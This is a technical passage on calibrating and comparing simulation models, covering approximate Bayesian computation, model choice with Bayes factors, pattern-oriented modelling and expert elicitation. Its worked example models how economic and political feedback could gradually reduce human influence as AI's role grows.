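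Dignum and colleagues compared both neural methods with approximate Bayesian computation on Schelling's model, using 500, 1,000 or 2,000 runs. All three methods usually recovered the share of similar neighbours that households wanted well when it was between 30% and 70%. Outside that range the neural methods did better, and ratio estimation did best overall. The neural methods also did better in most tests with two or four unknown parameters. They took 10 to 15 seconds with 1,000 runs and several minutes with 2,000, while approximate Bayesian computation was almost instant. This difference would hardly matter with a simulator that takes minutes per run.

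The comparison somewhat favours the neural methods because Dignum and colleagues used plain rejection, without regression adjustment or stages, and kept 10% of the runs. With one parameter spread evenly between 0 and 1, the closest tenth of the runs has to cover at least about a tenth of the range, however informative the data are.

Albert and colleagues tested stronger versions on four standard problems with known answers. Their algorithm generally matched or beat four neural methods and a sequential Monte Carlo version, although one neural method was clearly better on one problem. None of the problems was an agent-based model, so the two studies do not settle which approach is better for models of society.

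Zhang and colleagues compare neural methods only with one another. Their test case is the Brock-Hommes model, in which traders switch between ways of forecasting prices according to how well each has worked. The model has a usable likelihood, so they could check their estimates of four parameters against a near-exact posterior. The standard neural method used 10,000 simulator runs. Their version used 1,000, plus 9,000 artificial examples from a second network, and had a lower average error in both settings they tried. The average time fell from about 65 minutes to 10 in one setting and from 68 to 16 in the other.

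The source of the gain is less clear. In a controlled test, the artificial examples improved nine out of ten fits in one setting but worsened eight out of ten in the other. In the second setting, the full method's median error was no better than the standard method's. Each setting had only one simulated observation.

### When no parameter value can reproduce the summaries

All these comparisons used data from the model itself, so a correct parameter value always existed. Kelly and colleagues call a model incompatible if its expected summaries differ from the real ones at every parameter value.

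Suppose that in a real society politics counteracts economic loss, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.4. Then E is 8.33 and P is 4.17. The prior allows only values of b between 0 and 1, so the model cannot produce an E below 10. If the tolerance is below 1.67, the algorithm accepts no runs. A researcher who instead keeps the closest 1% of runs will always get a sample. As the number of runs grows, that sample will concentrate around a = 0.42 and b = 0, where the model comes closest to the observed E and P. The sample would look precise, but it would understate the effect of the economy on politics and would not show that politics counteracts the loss.

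This is typical of approximate Bayesian computation with a wrong model. The posterior concentrates around the parameter value whose summaries are closest to those of the data, and that value depends on the choice of summaries and distance. The intervals no longer contain the truth at the stated rate. Regression adjustment can make the results worse. With E as the only summary, it would move the accepted values of ab to about −0.17, outside the prior. This is close to the true value of −0.2 only because the model's equation also holds when b is negative.

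The other methods can fail less predictably. Kelly and colleagues generated data whose volatility changes over time, then fitted a model in which each value is a random shock plus θ times the previous shock. They summarised the data by the variance and the covariance between neighbouring values. The fitted model's expected variance is at least 1, but that of the process that generated the data was about 0.0007. The sensible estimate is θ = 0, because neighbouring values were uncorrelated.

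Approximate Bayesian computation converged on zero, and neural posterior estimation also did well. Synthetic likelihood gave several peaks away from zero, and a method that approximates the likelihood with a neural network gave an answer at the edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues say the behaviour of neural methods is hard to predict in such cases because the network receives data unlike anything in its training.

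Researchers can check for the problem by plotting the share of accepted runs against the tolerance. In the example with an observed E of 12.5, the share is roughly proportional to the tolerance, at 27% for 1.25 and 5% for 0.25. With an observed E of 8.33, the share is zero until the tolerance reaches 1.67. Researchers can also simulate new data from the posterior and compare them with the observations.

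Kelly and colleagues group the remedies into three strategies:

- **Robust summaries.** The researcher chooses statistics that the model can reproduce and that matter for the purpose, such as a median instead of a mean when a few records may be wrong.
- **A different loss function.** Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with another measure of misfit. In approximate Bayesian computation, this means choosing a distance that outliers affect less. One such distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole distributions and did best in a comparison with contaminated data.
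- **Adjustment parameters.** The researcher adds an unknown shift to each summary, with a prior that strongly favours zero but allows large values. If the posterior for a shift moves away from zero, the model cannot match that summary.

In the example, dropping E and keeping P gives a perfect fit with a between 0.29 and 0.42, which excludes the true value of 0.5. The ratio P/E gives exactly 0.5 because it does not depend on b, but choosing it requires knowing which link is wrong. Changing the distance does not help, because a = 0.42 and b = 0 is the best the model can do on both summaries at once. Robust distances are meant for occasional bad records, but the error here is systematic.

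Adjustment parameters would show that E is the summary the model cannot match, but the most plausible value of a would still be 0.42. They are more useful for finding the fault than for correcting the estimate. A modeller who saw that E had to be shifted down by 1.67 points might ask what could make economic losses smaller than the original shock, and then allow b to be negative. The same two observations would then give a = 0.5 and b = −0.4.

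## Why approximate Bayesian computation can choose the wrong model

Allowing b to be negative turns one model of social feedback into another. Researchers often have several rival models from the start and want to know how strongly the data support each one. Approximate Bayesian computation can assign each model a probability, but these probabilities can be badly wrong even when the method estimates each model's parameters well.

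The usual measure of support is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two rival models. Each probability is the model's likelihood averaged over the prior for its parameters. If the two models are equally plausible beforehand, a Bayes factor of 4 gives the favoured one a probability of 80%.

### The usual procedure

The procedure adds one draw to the rejection algorithm. Before each run, the researcher picks a model at random according to the models' prior probabilities, then draws parameter values from that model's prior. Each model's share of the accepted runs is its estimated probability.

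Suppose models A and B are equally probable before the data are considered. If 600 of 1,000 accepted runs come from A and 400 from B, A has an estimated posterior probability of 60%, and the estimated Bayes factor is 1.5 in favour of A.

Population geneticists use this procedure to choose between possible histories of a species. Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, give the example of the western corn rootworm, a maize pest that invaded Europe. Biologists believed the outbreaks in Western Europe had spread from the first one in Central Europe. In 2005, Miller and colleagues used approximate Bayesian computation to compare the possible routes and concluded that the pest had arrived from North America at least three times.

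### Four riots in four years

Robert and colleagues object that a summary can be sufficient for the parameters of each model, so that it gives the same posterior as the full data, but insufficient for choosing between the models. They prove this with two simple models of counts.

Suppose a historian has riot counts x₁ to xₙ for n years, which add up to S. In a Poisson model, riots occur independently at an average rate of λ per year. In a geometric model, the number of riots in a year is the number of tails before a coin with probability p of heads first lands heads, as if one riot could set off the next. For the same average, the geometric model produces more years without riots and more years with several.

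Under the Poisson model, the probability of the full record is e^(−nλ) λ^S / (x₁! × … × xₙ!), and the probability of the total is e^(−nλ) (nλ)^S / S!. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of the yearly pattern once the total is known:

S! / (n^S × x₁! × … × xₙ!)

Since λ has cancelled out, the total contains all the record's information about λ. Under the geometric model, every record with the same total has the same probability, p^n (1 − p)^S. There are C(n+S−1, S) such records, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m, so each has probability 1 / C(n+S−1, S) given the total. This probability doesn't depend on p, so the total is sufficient for p as well.

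The two pattern probabilities are different, however, and a comparison that uses only S leaves them out. The true Bayes factor for Poisson against geometric is therefore

(factor from S alone) × S! C(n+S−1, S) / (n^S × x₁! × … × xₙ!).

With four riots in four years, the second part is 3.28 (24 × 35 / 256) divided by the product of the factorials. Robert and colleagues use an exponential prior with mean 1 for λ and a uniform prior for p, which make the factor from S alone 1.47.

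| Riots per year | Missing part | True Bayes factor | Probability of Poisson from S alone | Probability of Poisson from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.28 | 4.84 | 60% | 83% |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.64 | 2.42 | 60% | 71% |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.137 | 0.20 | 60% | 17% |

Approximate Bayesian computation with S as its summary gives 60% for all three records, although the evidence in the first is 24 times as favourable to the Poisson model as the evidence in the last. These figures assume a tolerance of zero and unlimited runs, so the tolerance is not the cause.

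A longer record does not help, because the factor from S alone approaches (1 + θ)² e^(−θ) whichever model is true, where θ is the average count. This limit is again 1.47 when θ is 1. (The paper prints it with an extra factor of 1/θ, which a direct calculation does not give, but the two agree at θ = 1.) The missing part keeps growing with the length of the record, and is typically in the thousands for a hundred Poisson counts that average 1.

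An insufficient summary does less damage to parameter estimates than to model choice. It makes the estimates less precise, but more data will usually make up for that. In model choice, the omitted information can shift the Bayes factor by any amount towards either model, and nobody can calculate the shift without the likelihood.

### How large the errors were in realistic cases

Robert and colleagues also ran two experiments on simulated genetic data for three populations. Each experiment had two possible population histories and 100 data sets, whose size they picked to make it hard to choose between the histories. They compared the probabilities that approximate Bayesian computation gave the histories with those from importance sampling, a slow method that approximates the likelihood itself.

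The first experiment had one unknown parameter, the population size. The two methods hardly ever favoured different histories with 24 summaries, but they disagreed in 12% of cases with 15. The second experiment had six unknown parameters and 24 summaries, and the methods disagreed in 26% of cases. Importance sampling is itself an approximation, but its results were stable when the team repeated it ten times on each of five data sets.

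When the team increased the data from 5 genetic markers to 50 and from 15 individuals per population to 100, approximate Bayesian computation chose the correct history every time. So the method can work with plenty of data and suitable summaries, but a modeller with one country's history is in a situation closer to the first two experiments.

*Why approximate Bayesian computational (ABC) methods cannot handle model choice problems* (2011) reports a test with two time-series models. Each value depends on the previous random shock in one model and on the previous two in the other. For data from the two-shock model, the true Bayes factor in its favour was 17.7, but the ABC estimate stayed at about 2.3 as the tolerance fell. With equal priors, ABC therefore gave the correct model a probability of 70% instead of 95%.

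### When a summary does separate two models

Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, worked out which summaries lead to the right model as the record grows. Under some technical conditions, this depends on the summary's long-run average. If the wrong model cannot reproduce that average at any parameter values, the Bayes factor will eventually favour the right model.

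If both models can reproduce the average of the summary, the Bayes factor will favour the one with fewer effective parameters (roughly, those that affect the summary), whichever model is true. If both have the same number of effective parameters, the Bayes factor will never settle which model is true. The total number of riots therefore fails as a summary, because λ and p can each be set to match any average count.

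When one model is a special case of another, the larger model can always reproduce what the smaller one does. The preference for fewer effective parameters then helps the researcher choose the smaller model when it is true, provided that the summary changes with the extra parameter. The theorem does not cover the case in which neither model can reproduce the summary.

Marin and colleagues illustrate the result with the normal distribution and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have a variance of 1 and an unknown centre. With the mean, median and variance as summaries, the probability of the normal model looked much the same whichever distribution had produced the data, even with 1,000 observations. The median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of an observation from the median, works much better. Its long-run value is 0.67 for the normal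 distribution and 0.49 for the Laplace, wherever the centre is. With this summary, the probabilities moved towards 0 or 1 as the data grew.

In their genetic example, two populations separated 60 generations ago and a third split off from one of them 30 generations ago. The genetic distance between two populations is proportional to the mutation rate and to the time since they separated. The distance between the third population and the first is not enough to tell which older population the third came from, because the wrong history reproduces that distance if the mutation rate is halved or doubled. No mutation rate makes the wrong history match the distances to both older populations.

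Researchers can check the condition by simulation. They fit each model using the chosen summaries, simulate new data from each posterior, and compare the average summaries. If the averages differ by no more than chance would explain, the summaries are unsuitable for choosing between the models. In 100 trials with the normal and Laplace distributions, this check found no difference about 95% of the time when the summaries were the mean, median and variance, and always found one when they included the median absolute deviation.

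### The defence

Population geneticists had already defended approximate Bayesian computation against Templeton, who questioned in 2008 and 2010 whether it was a valid way to test hypotheses. Several groups replied in 2010, and Robert signed two of the replies. One argument was that Bayes factors are a legitimate way to compare models and automatically penalise complexity. Robert and colleagues accept this but object that the number the method returns may be far from the Bayes factor.

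Didelot, Everitt, Johansen and Lawson had derived the same missing part independently but still recommended the method. They showed that models in the exponential family, the class with a fixed number of sufficient statistics, always have a set of summaries that is also sufficient for choosing between the models. For the riots, adding the product of the factorials to S is enough. Robert and colleagues reply that this is correct but rarely useful, because most models that need approximate Bayesian computation are outside that family.

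Prangle concluded in 2015 that researchers could trust approximate Bayesian computation about as much for choosing models as for estimating parameters, because theory and practical techniques now existed for finding informative summaries. In *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015), Marin, Pudlo and colleagues wrote that they did not trust the probabilities from the standard algorithm. Both positions are defensible, because good summaries can make the choice of model reliable even when the estimated probabilities, which a decision-maker may need, are inaccurate.

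### Remedies

*Semi-automatic selection of summary statistics for ABC model choice* (2013) proves that a comparison of M models needs only M − 1 summaries. For two models, one number is enough, such as the probability of the first model given the full data. Researchers can estimate this probability with a regression on simulated data, much as Fearnhead and Prangle did for parameters, but here the regression predicts which model produced each data set. For the riots, the regression would need an input that measures how clustered they are.

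*Considerate Approaches to Achieving Sufficiency for ABC model selection* (2011) instead selects summary statistics from a list of candidates. It finds the statistics needed to estimate each model's parameters, pools them, and adds any others needed to compare the models. The pooled set can be large, which makes close matches between simulated and observed statistics rare.

**Random forests.** Pudlo, Marin and colleagues (2014), in *Reliable ABC model choice via random forests*, treat model choice as a classification problem. They simulate thousands of data sets from each model, then grow about 500 decision trees. They fit each tree to a random resample of the simulations, which it sorts by a series of tests, such as whether a certain summary is below a certain value. The method selects the model to which most trees assign the observed data.

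The team tested this on ten possible invasion routes of the harlequin ladybird and on six possible histories of four human populations. The table shows the share of simulated data sets that each method, trained on 50,000 simulations, assigned to the wrong model.

| Data | Standard method, all summaries | Standard method, combined summaries | Random forest, both sets of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
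| Ladybird (10 models) | 51.0% | 37.9% | 34.4% |
| Human populations (6 models) | 17.8% | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The combined summaries are weighted sums chosen to separate the models as far as possible. Most of the improvement comes from these summaries rather than from the forest, but the forest needs far fewer simulations. Pudlo and colleagues estimate that it cuts computing time by a factor of about 50.

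Useless summaries also have little effect on the random forest. In their 2015 review, Marin and colleagues ran a test with three models and added ten columns of random noise to three good summaries. The standard method's error rate rose from 27.7% to 52.6%, while the forest's rose only from 27.6% to 28.6%. The lowest possible rate was about 24.5%.

Because the share of trees that vote for a model is not its probability, Pudlo and colleagues train a second forest to predict how often the first one is wrong for data like those observed. For the ladybird, this gave the winning route a probability of 46%, compared with about 60% in an earlier analysis. But a forest cannot recover information that the summaries leave out. In their time-series test, the best method that used summaries chose the wrong model 16% of the time, compared with 12% for an exact calculation from the full data.

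**Checking the error rate by simulation.** Robert and colleagues recommend simulating data from each model and counting how often the procedure picks the wrong one. In their second genetic experiment, it picked the wrong model for 14.5% of the data sets simulated under one history and 12.5% of those simulated under the other. This check works with any method of choosing a model, but it gives an average error rate over all the data sets the priors can produce, and the observed data may be an unusually hard case. It also assumes that one of the models is right. Pudlo and colleagues advise against choosing at all if none of the models can produce data close to the observations.

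**Neural networks.** *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) compares four neural approaches of two types. One type trains a network to estimate model-level quantities directly, such as the probability of each model. The other estimates the posterior for the parameters and uses Bayes' theorem to work back to the probability of the data:

p(data) = prior × likelihood / posterior

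This formula gives the same result at every parameter value, so a network whose answer changes with the value must be wrong. Using the formula requires a likelihood or a learned substitute. The software package *BayesFlow 2* (2026) includes model comparison.

With enough simulations, a flexible enough network's output approaches the correct probability given its input. If the input is only the total number of riots, the network will learn to return 60% for all three records. A network given the full record can avoid this.

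### A threshold or a smooth decline

Rival accounts of gradual disempowerment raise the same problem. Human influence might decline smoothly as outside pressure grows. Or the feedback between economy and politics might tighten until it crosses a threshold, after which losses feed on themselves. The two-coupling example can represent both accounts if each trip round the loop takes a year. Next year's economic loss is then

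d + ab × (this year's loss) + a random shock with standard deviation s.

While d and ab are constant, the loss averages d / (1 − ab), and the threshold is at ab = 1. Suppose that in the smooth model d slowly rises from 10 to 40 while ab stays at 0.2, and that in the threshold model ab slowly rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while d stays at 10. The average loss then rises from 12.5 to 50 points in both models.

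| Summary | Smooth decline | Approaching a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss at the end | 50 | 50 |
| Variance of the yearly fluctuations | 1.04s² throughout | Rises from 1.04s² to 2.78s² |
| Correlation between one year's fluctuation and the next | 0.2 throughout | Rises from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Average loss five years after d falls to zero | 0.02 | 16.4 |

Each model can match the level reached, so it cannot distinguish between them. A researcher who used it to choose a model would get an answer that depended on the priors. For example, if the final ab in the threshold model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the prior for the final d in the smooth model is uniform up to 50, a loss of 50 gives the smooth model a probability of 80%. That probability falls to 67% if the prior for d extends to 100, and to 50% if it extends to 200. Measuring the loss more precisely would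 not change these figures.

The change in variance distinguishes the models better. In the smooth model, the variance is the same at the end as at the start, whatever the values of d and s. A threshold model could also show almost no change in variance if ab hardly moved, but then it could not reach a loss of 50 with d at 10. The level and the change in variance together therefore separate the models, much as the two genetic distances did. If the random shocks grow over time, the variance will rise in the smooth model too. The correlation between successive years is safer, because it doesn't depend on the size of the shocks.

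Both summaries require long records. Even if yearly values are independent, a variance estimated from twenty of them has a standard error of about a third of its value. The estimate is worse when values persist from year to year, as they do near the threshold. A large, sudden shock can also push a society over a threshold without any earlier rise in variance.

The models in the table differ most in their recovery after a reversal, but comparing recovery requires an episode in which the pressure ended and the record continued for some years. Even then, a smooth model in which institutions take decades to rebuild would also show slow recovery. Researchers who find that model plausible should include it as a third candidate. Before looking at the historical record, they could simulate records of the same length from each model and count how often they would choose the wrong model using their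 summaries.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. Data from a period in which AI's role is still growing can show how much influence people have lost, but not whether they could regain it.

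## Pattern-oriented modelling: several patterns at different scales

Two models with the same average loss may differ in how much the loss fluctuates, so a researcher who looks at both features can tell them apart. Pattern-oriented modelling is a method based on this idea. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) presented the method in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* as a general strategy for designing, testing and analysing agent-based models, and most of its users are ecologists.

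A pattern is any recognisable regularity in the observations, from a measured average to a rough trend. Many wrong models can reproduce a single pattern. *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simple model of wolves and sheep whose populations rise and fall in cycles as real ones do, although it ignores age, body condition and social structure, all of which affect real predators and prey. A model that matches one pattern by luck is unlikely to match several others too, especially if they concern different levels, such as individual movements and total population size.

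Strong patterns clearly indicate the process behind them and are usually numerical. Weak patterns are often qualitative, and many different processes could produce them. Gallagher and colleagues report that several weak patterns together can be as informative as one strong pattern, or more so.

Pattern-oriented modelling aims for structural realism, meaning that the model reproduces the observations for the right reasons. As a crowded stand of plants grows, some plants die and the average weight of the survivors rises along a characteristic line. A modeller could write a formula for that line into the program and match it perfectly, but would learn little about why it occurs. In a structurally realistic model, each plant has a position and competes with its neighbours for light, and the line emerges from that competition.

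### The procedure

The steps below draw on descriptions by proponents in two papers, *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* (Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm, 2012) and *From known to unknown unknowns through pattern-oriented modelling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

1. List the patterns that matter for the model's purpose, at several levels if possible.
2. Give the model whatever it needs for those patterns to appear. To reproduce the age structure of a population, for instance, the simulated animals must have ages.
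3. Set a pass criterion for each pattern, such as a range that the simulated average has to fall within.
4. Run the model at many parameter settings and discard every setting that fails any criterion.
5. If a process is poorly understood, write rival submodels of it, try each one in the full model, and reject those that cannot reproduce all the patterns.
6. Test the result on patterns that played no part in the earlier steps.

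The fourth step resembles history matching, which also rejects a setting for one bad miss. But in pattern-oriented modelling, modellers usually set the pass range directly, without separate allowances for measurement error and model discrepancy.

The sixth step can provide the best evidence, because nobody has tuned the model to those patterns. Wang and colleagues cite BEFORE, a model of natural beech forests. It predicted that neighbouring canopy trees differ in age by 60 years on average, and data from surveys decades earlier confirmed this.

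### The two-coupling example

Requiring the economic loss E to be within 10% of 12.5 points is the same as using the rejection algorithm's tolerance of 1.25, which kept 27% of the unit square. Also requiring P/E to be within 10% of 0.5 keeps about 3%.

The second pattern works so well because P/E equals a, whatever the value of b. It confines a to between 0.45 and 0.55, and the first pattern then confines b to between 0.20 and 0.61. Requiring P to be within 10% of 6.25 would keep the same share of the square, but a could range from 0.41 to 0.61, because P depends on both couplings. In a model with all six links between economy, culture and politics, the most useful patterns would be those that each depend on a single link. They might come from episodes in which the other links had little effect.

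Weak patterns can also exclude a lot. The third pattern below comes from a hypothetical second episode in which the shock hit politics first, so the ratio of the economic loss to the political loss equals b.

| Pattern | Share of the square that passes |
|---|---|
| Feedback added between a tenth and a half to the original shock (E between 11 and 15) | 39% |
| Politics lost between a quarter and three quarters as much as the economy | 50% |
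| In the second episode, the economy lost less than half as much as politics | 50% |
| All three | 15% |

A historian might be able to defend all three statements without precise measurements. Together, the statements exclude more than the 10% criterion on E does.

The researcher could instead hold back the second episode as a test. The societies that passed the two 10% criteria predict that the economy lost 20% to 61% as much as politics in that episode. But 40% of all the societies in the square also fall in that range, so a correct prediction would only mildly support the model.

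### Lynx in Germany

Kramer-Schadt, Revilla and colleagues (2007), in *Patterns for parameters in simulation models*, describe a model of young lynx looking for new territory, which they built to study how road deaths affect the links between patches of habitat in Germany. They needed to know how a lynx moves within a day, but tracking data gave only its position from one day to the next. They therefore released simulated lynx where the real ones had set out, let them travel for the same length of time, and compared the results with four patterns:

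- **Habitat use.** The lynx had to spend more than 81% of their time in suitable habitat.
- **Greatest distance.** The observed average for the farthest distance from the starting point, 41.7 km, had to lie within one standard deviation of the simulated average.
- **Study area.** The lynx had to stay within the area where lynx were known to live.
- **Daily distances.** The distribution of distances covered in a day had to be close to the observed one.

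The team tried four movement rules and varied unknown parameters such as the number of steps per day. It ran each setting 100 times and compared the average with the patterns. The table shows the share of settings that passed.

| Movement rule | Settings | Habitat use | Greatest distance | Study area | Daily distances | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70 | 0% | 59% | 3% | 26% | 0% |
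| Random, tending to keep direction | 700 | 0% | 60% | 4% | 25% | 0% |
| Preferring suitable habitat | 840 | 76% | 45% | 58% | 26% | 11% |
| Preferring suitable habitat and tending to keep direction | 8,400 | 86% | 56% | 46% | 37% | 18% |

The random rules matched the greatest distance slightly better than the other rules did, but habitat use is a strong enough pattern to reject them by itself. Combining the patterns mattered more for the parameters of the two remaining rules, where it removed more than 80% of the settings.

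The patterns did not establish whether lynx tend to keep their direction. Treating the shares in the last column as in approximate Bayesian model choice would give a Bayes factor of only about 1.7 in favour of the more complicated rule, and that figure would depend on the ranges over which the team varied the parameters. Kramer-Schadt and colleagues expect the method to leave many acceptable parameter settings rather than a single best answer. They recommend it for rare and elusive species, for which any data are valuable.

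### Field voles in Finland, Denmark and Sweden

Topping and colleagues applied the approach to a large model that had existed for about ten years. The model simulates individual field voles in a detailed landscape with weather, crops and farmers. The team adjusted 17 parameters to match four sets of patterns:

- the sex ratio, female density and age structure of a Finnish population that a biologist trapped in 1968;
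- 22 vole densities in different habitats and seasons, which the model had to match to within a factor of about 1.6 on average;
- the distances that Swedish voles moved between traps and from their birthplaces;
- three kinds of population change, from stable five-year cycles to small, irregular fluctuations.

The team fitted the first set, then the second, and rechecked the first whenever a later set required a change. This took about 48,000 runs, each lasting between 30 minutes and 12 hours.

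At first, settings that matched the Finnish population closely gave unacceptable densities in the second set. The team had placed the Finnish voles in a simple block of good habitat, so voles that moved away died at the wrong rates. The real voles had lived on an island, which the team then rebuilt from satellite images and tourist descriptions of its old woods and orchards. When the team fitted the model again, one setting could match all four sets reasonably well, although the Finnish age structure fitted less closely than when the Finnish set was fitted alone. One sex ratio was 2.1% from its target, just outside the team's limit of 2%.

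Without the second set, the team might never have noticed the problem. But the details of the rebuilt island were probably inaccurate too, and Topping and colleagues warn that a model can become over-fitted to a poorly described study. Historical records have the same weakness. Before comparing a simulated town with a newspaper's count of riots, a modeller would have to decide which simulated riots the newspaper would have reported.

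The exercise also changed the model's structure. For example, the team added a risk of death each time a vole moved away from its territory, which made an existing rule about starvation unnecessary. Infanticide by males made no difference to the fit, but the team kept it because biologists know it happens and it could matter in sparse populations. Wang and colleagues argue that using patterns to choose a model's parts leads to a useful middle level of complexity, but the patterns gave no reason to include infanticide.

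Topping and colleagues used all four sets for fitting, so none was left for an independent test. As a partial substitute, they compared the fitted territory sizes and breeding ages with published field estimates, and the two agreed well. They fitted the model largely by hand, one step at a time, which produced a single good setting. They acknowledge that a different one might fit better.

### Milan, Warsaw and Dublin

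Verstegen and Goch (2022), in *Pattern-oriented calibration and validation of urban growth models*, applied the approach to cellular automata, which divide a map into cells and update each cell by rules that depend on its surroundings. Modellers usually calibrate such models of urban growth by counting the cells the model predicts correctly. Verstegen and Goch compared this with calibration on patterns at several scales.

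The models of Milan and Warsaw chosen with several patterns outperformed those calibrated on one, by up to 25% and 30% respectively. They also included more of the factors that drive growth. The relative importance of those factors matched how each city spreads, with Milan filling gaps between several centres and Warsaw growing in ribbons.

No model was good for Dublin, which expands at its edges around a single centre. Using several patterns helped to reveal this, whereas the cell-by-cell comparison did not. The Dublin result may be the most useful of the three for modellers of society, because their models could also lack an important process.

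### How often modellers use it

Few modellers describe their use of patterns as explicitly as these three teams. In June 2020, Gallagher and colleagues searched a large database of scientific papers and found that the number of papers on agent-based models had risen rapidly, but the number mentioning pattern-oriented modelling had not risen meaningfully in a decade. The search would have missed modellers who use the method without naming it, as Topping and colleagues say many experienced modellers do.

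Gallagher and colleagues suggest that newcomers also find it hard to identify useful patterns and are often unsure when and how to apply them. Practice varies widely. Many modellers judge the match between simulated and observed time series by eye. Others calculate errors, rank the settings on each pattern and add up the ranks, or weight some patterns more than others. A reader therefore learns little from the label "pattern-oriented" without knowing which patterns the modellers used, how wide the pass ranges were and which patterns they held back.

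### Criticisms and replies

**The modeller may choose the patterns after seeing which ones the model reproduces.** Gallagher and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective and often reflects what researchers already know. They advise choosing patterns that suit the model's purpose, covering every relevant level, and reserving some patterns for testing. Publishing the list before the first run would be a further safeguard. But reserving patterns is hard when there are few, and a historian with three usable patterns for six couplings might have none to spare.

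**The pass ranges are arbitrary.** Topping and colleagues describe one of their own pass marks in those words. Their ranges also differed greatly in strictness. Sex ratios had to match within 2%, but simulated males could pass on their farthest movements with an average of 41.9 metres, compared with 28.6 in the field, because the range extended 19 metres either way. In the two-coupling example, the choice of range can decide the main question:

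| Range around E = 12.5 and P/E = 0.5 | Share of the square kept | Values of b kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 0.20 to 0.61 |
| 20% | 13.5% | 0 to 0.83 |

With a range of 10%, the researcher would conclude that political loss feeds back into the economy, but with 20% they might find no feedback. Gallagher and colleagues reply that ranges should reflect the uncertainty in the observations, because very narrow ranges make a model fit noise. That helps when someone has measured the uncertainty. Otherwise, the modeller can at least report the results for several ranges.

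**Dependent patterns may count twice.** In the example, requiring the loss to be within 10% of 1.25 times the original shock repeats the criterion on E. In a pass-or-fail filter, the repetition is harmless because it excludes nothing new. It matters if a modeller sums errors or ranks across patterns, or presents the number of matched patterns as evidence.

Topping and colleagues avoided patterns that repeated one another, but they regard some dependence as a strength. If patterns were completely independent, a modeller might match each one by adjusting a different parameter, and the match would not make the model more credible. In the two-coupling example, the researcher can set a to match P/E and then b to match E, so the equations would fit many pairs of observations even if they were wrong. A third pattern, such as the loss in the second episode, would test the equations because no parameter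 is left to adjust.

Judging each pattern as pass or fail discards information. Societies with E at 12.5 and 13.7 count equally as passing the 10% criterion, while one at 13.8 fails. The method also gives no probabilities for the settings that pass. Several ecologists have responded by combining the method with approximate Bayesian computation, using the patterns as summary statistics.

### Combining patterns with approximate Bayesian computation

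van der Vaart, Beaumont and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration and evaluation of individual-based models using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, examined whether the simple rejection algorithm is practical for complex models of individual animals. Their version always keeps the closest runs, so the researcher does not need a pass range for each pattern, but should still check that the runs it keeps match all of them. van der Vaart, Prangle and Sibly (2018), in *Taking error into account when fitting models using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, then developed a version that allows for error. It improved both the parameter estimates and their intervals in a toy example and in a 14-parameter model of earthworms.

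Approximate Bayesian computation also works when some patterns are held back for testing. Gallagher and colleagues describe an elephant model whose developers used this method to calibrate 11 unknown parameters on patterns from one population, then tested the model on the same patterns in other family groups.

Adding patterns does not always make the estimates more precise. *Assessing the dynamics of natural populations by fitting individual-based models* reports a study that combined ringing records, which follow marked animals, with genetic data. For most quantities, the combination was no more accurate than the more informative of the two types alone, but it gave robust estimates of all the unknown quantities at the same time. A second pattern is most useful when it constrains something the first leaves open, as P/E does in the two-coupling example.

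## Expert judgement for parameters that no data can inform

When no record or pattern constrains a parameter such as a coupling strength, its posterior is the same as its prior, so the choice of prior determines the result. Structured expert judgement gives that choice to several specialists, who follow a fixed procedure and write down their estimates and reasons.

### Why a flat prior is a strong assumption

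A flat prior treats every value in a range alike, but it is not neutral, because someone has to choose the range and the scale. In the two-coupling example, limits of 0 and 1 on a and b keep ab below 1, the threshold at which losses feed on themselves. Raising both upper limits to 1.5 would increase the prior chance of runaway loss from zero to about 20%, without any evidence to support the change.

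The scale on which a prior is flat matters too. One modeller might work with a and another with 1/a, the points of economic loss needed to cause one point of political loss. Even if both agree that a lies between 0.1 and 1, a flat prior on a gives a 56% chance that a exceeds 0.5, while a flat prior on 1/a gives 11%.

### Asking about quantities that experts can picture

Historians cannot observe a, but they can estimate how many points of political influence people would lose if they lost 10 points of economic influence. Since P = aE, dividing that estimate by 10 gives a.

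Suppose an expert gives the political loss a median of 4 points and quartiles of 2.5 and 5.5. A beta distribution with density 12a(1 − a)² fits these answers well, with 26%, 52% and 76% of its probability below a = 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55. Replacing the flat prior on a with this distribution, while keeping the flat prior on b, lowers the chance that feedback at least doubles the original shock from 15% to 6%.

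The question must state that the 10 points are the total economic loss, including feedback. Otherwise, an expert who pictures a direct shock of 10 points in a society with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 will correctly answer 6.25, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that a is 0.625. In a real study, the analyst would also have to define influence using a recorded quantity, such as labour's share of national income.

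Experts may also confuse a conditional forecast with a causal one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the difference with an election. If a bad economy helps the opposition to win, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, countries where people lose economic influence may already have weak parliaments. An expert who reasons from such countries will include some of the effect of weak parliaments in their estimate of a. It is better to ask the expert to compare the same country with and without the economic loss.

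### The Sheffield framework

People who estimate a range usually make it too narrow (overconfidence), and their answers tend to stay close to the first number they hear (anchoring). Elicitation protocols are designed to reduce both problems.

*SHELF* (Gosling, 2018) describes the Sheffield framework as a way for a group to share information and reach a consensus with the help of a facilitator.

1. The organisers give the experts a dossier of evidence and train them on practice questions.
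2. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, then a median and quartiles.
3. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows the group all of them.
4. The experts discuss why they differ.
5. The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
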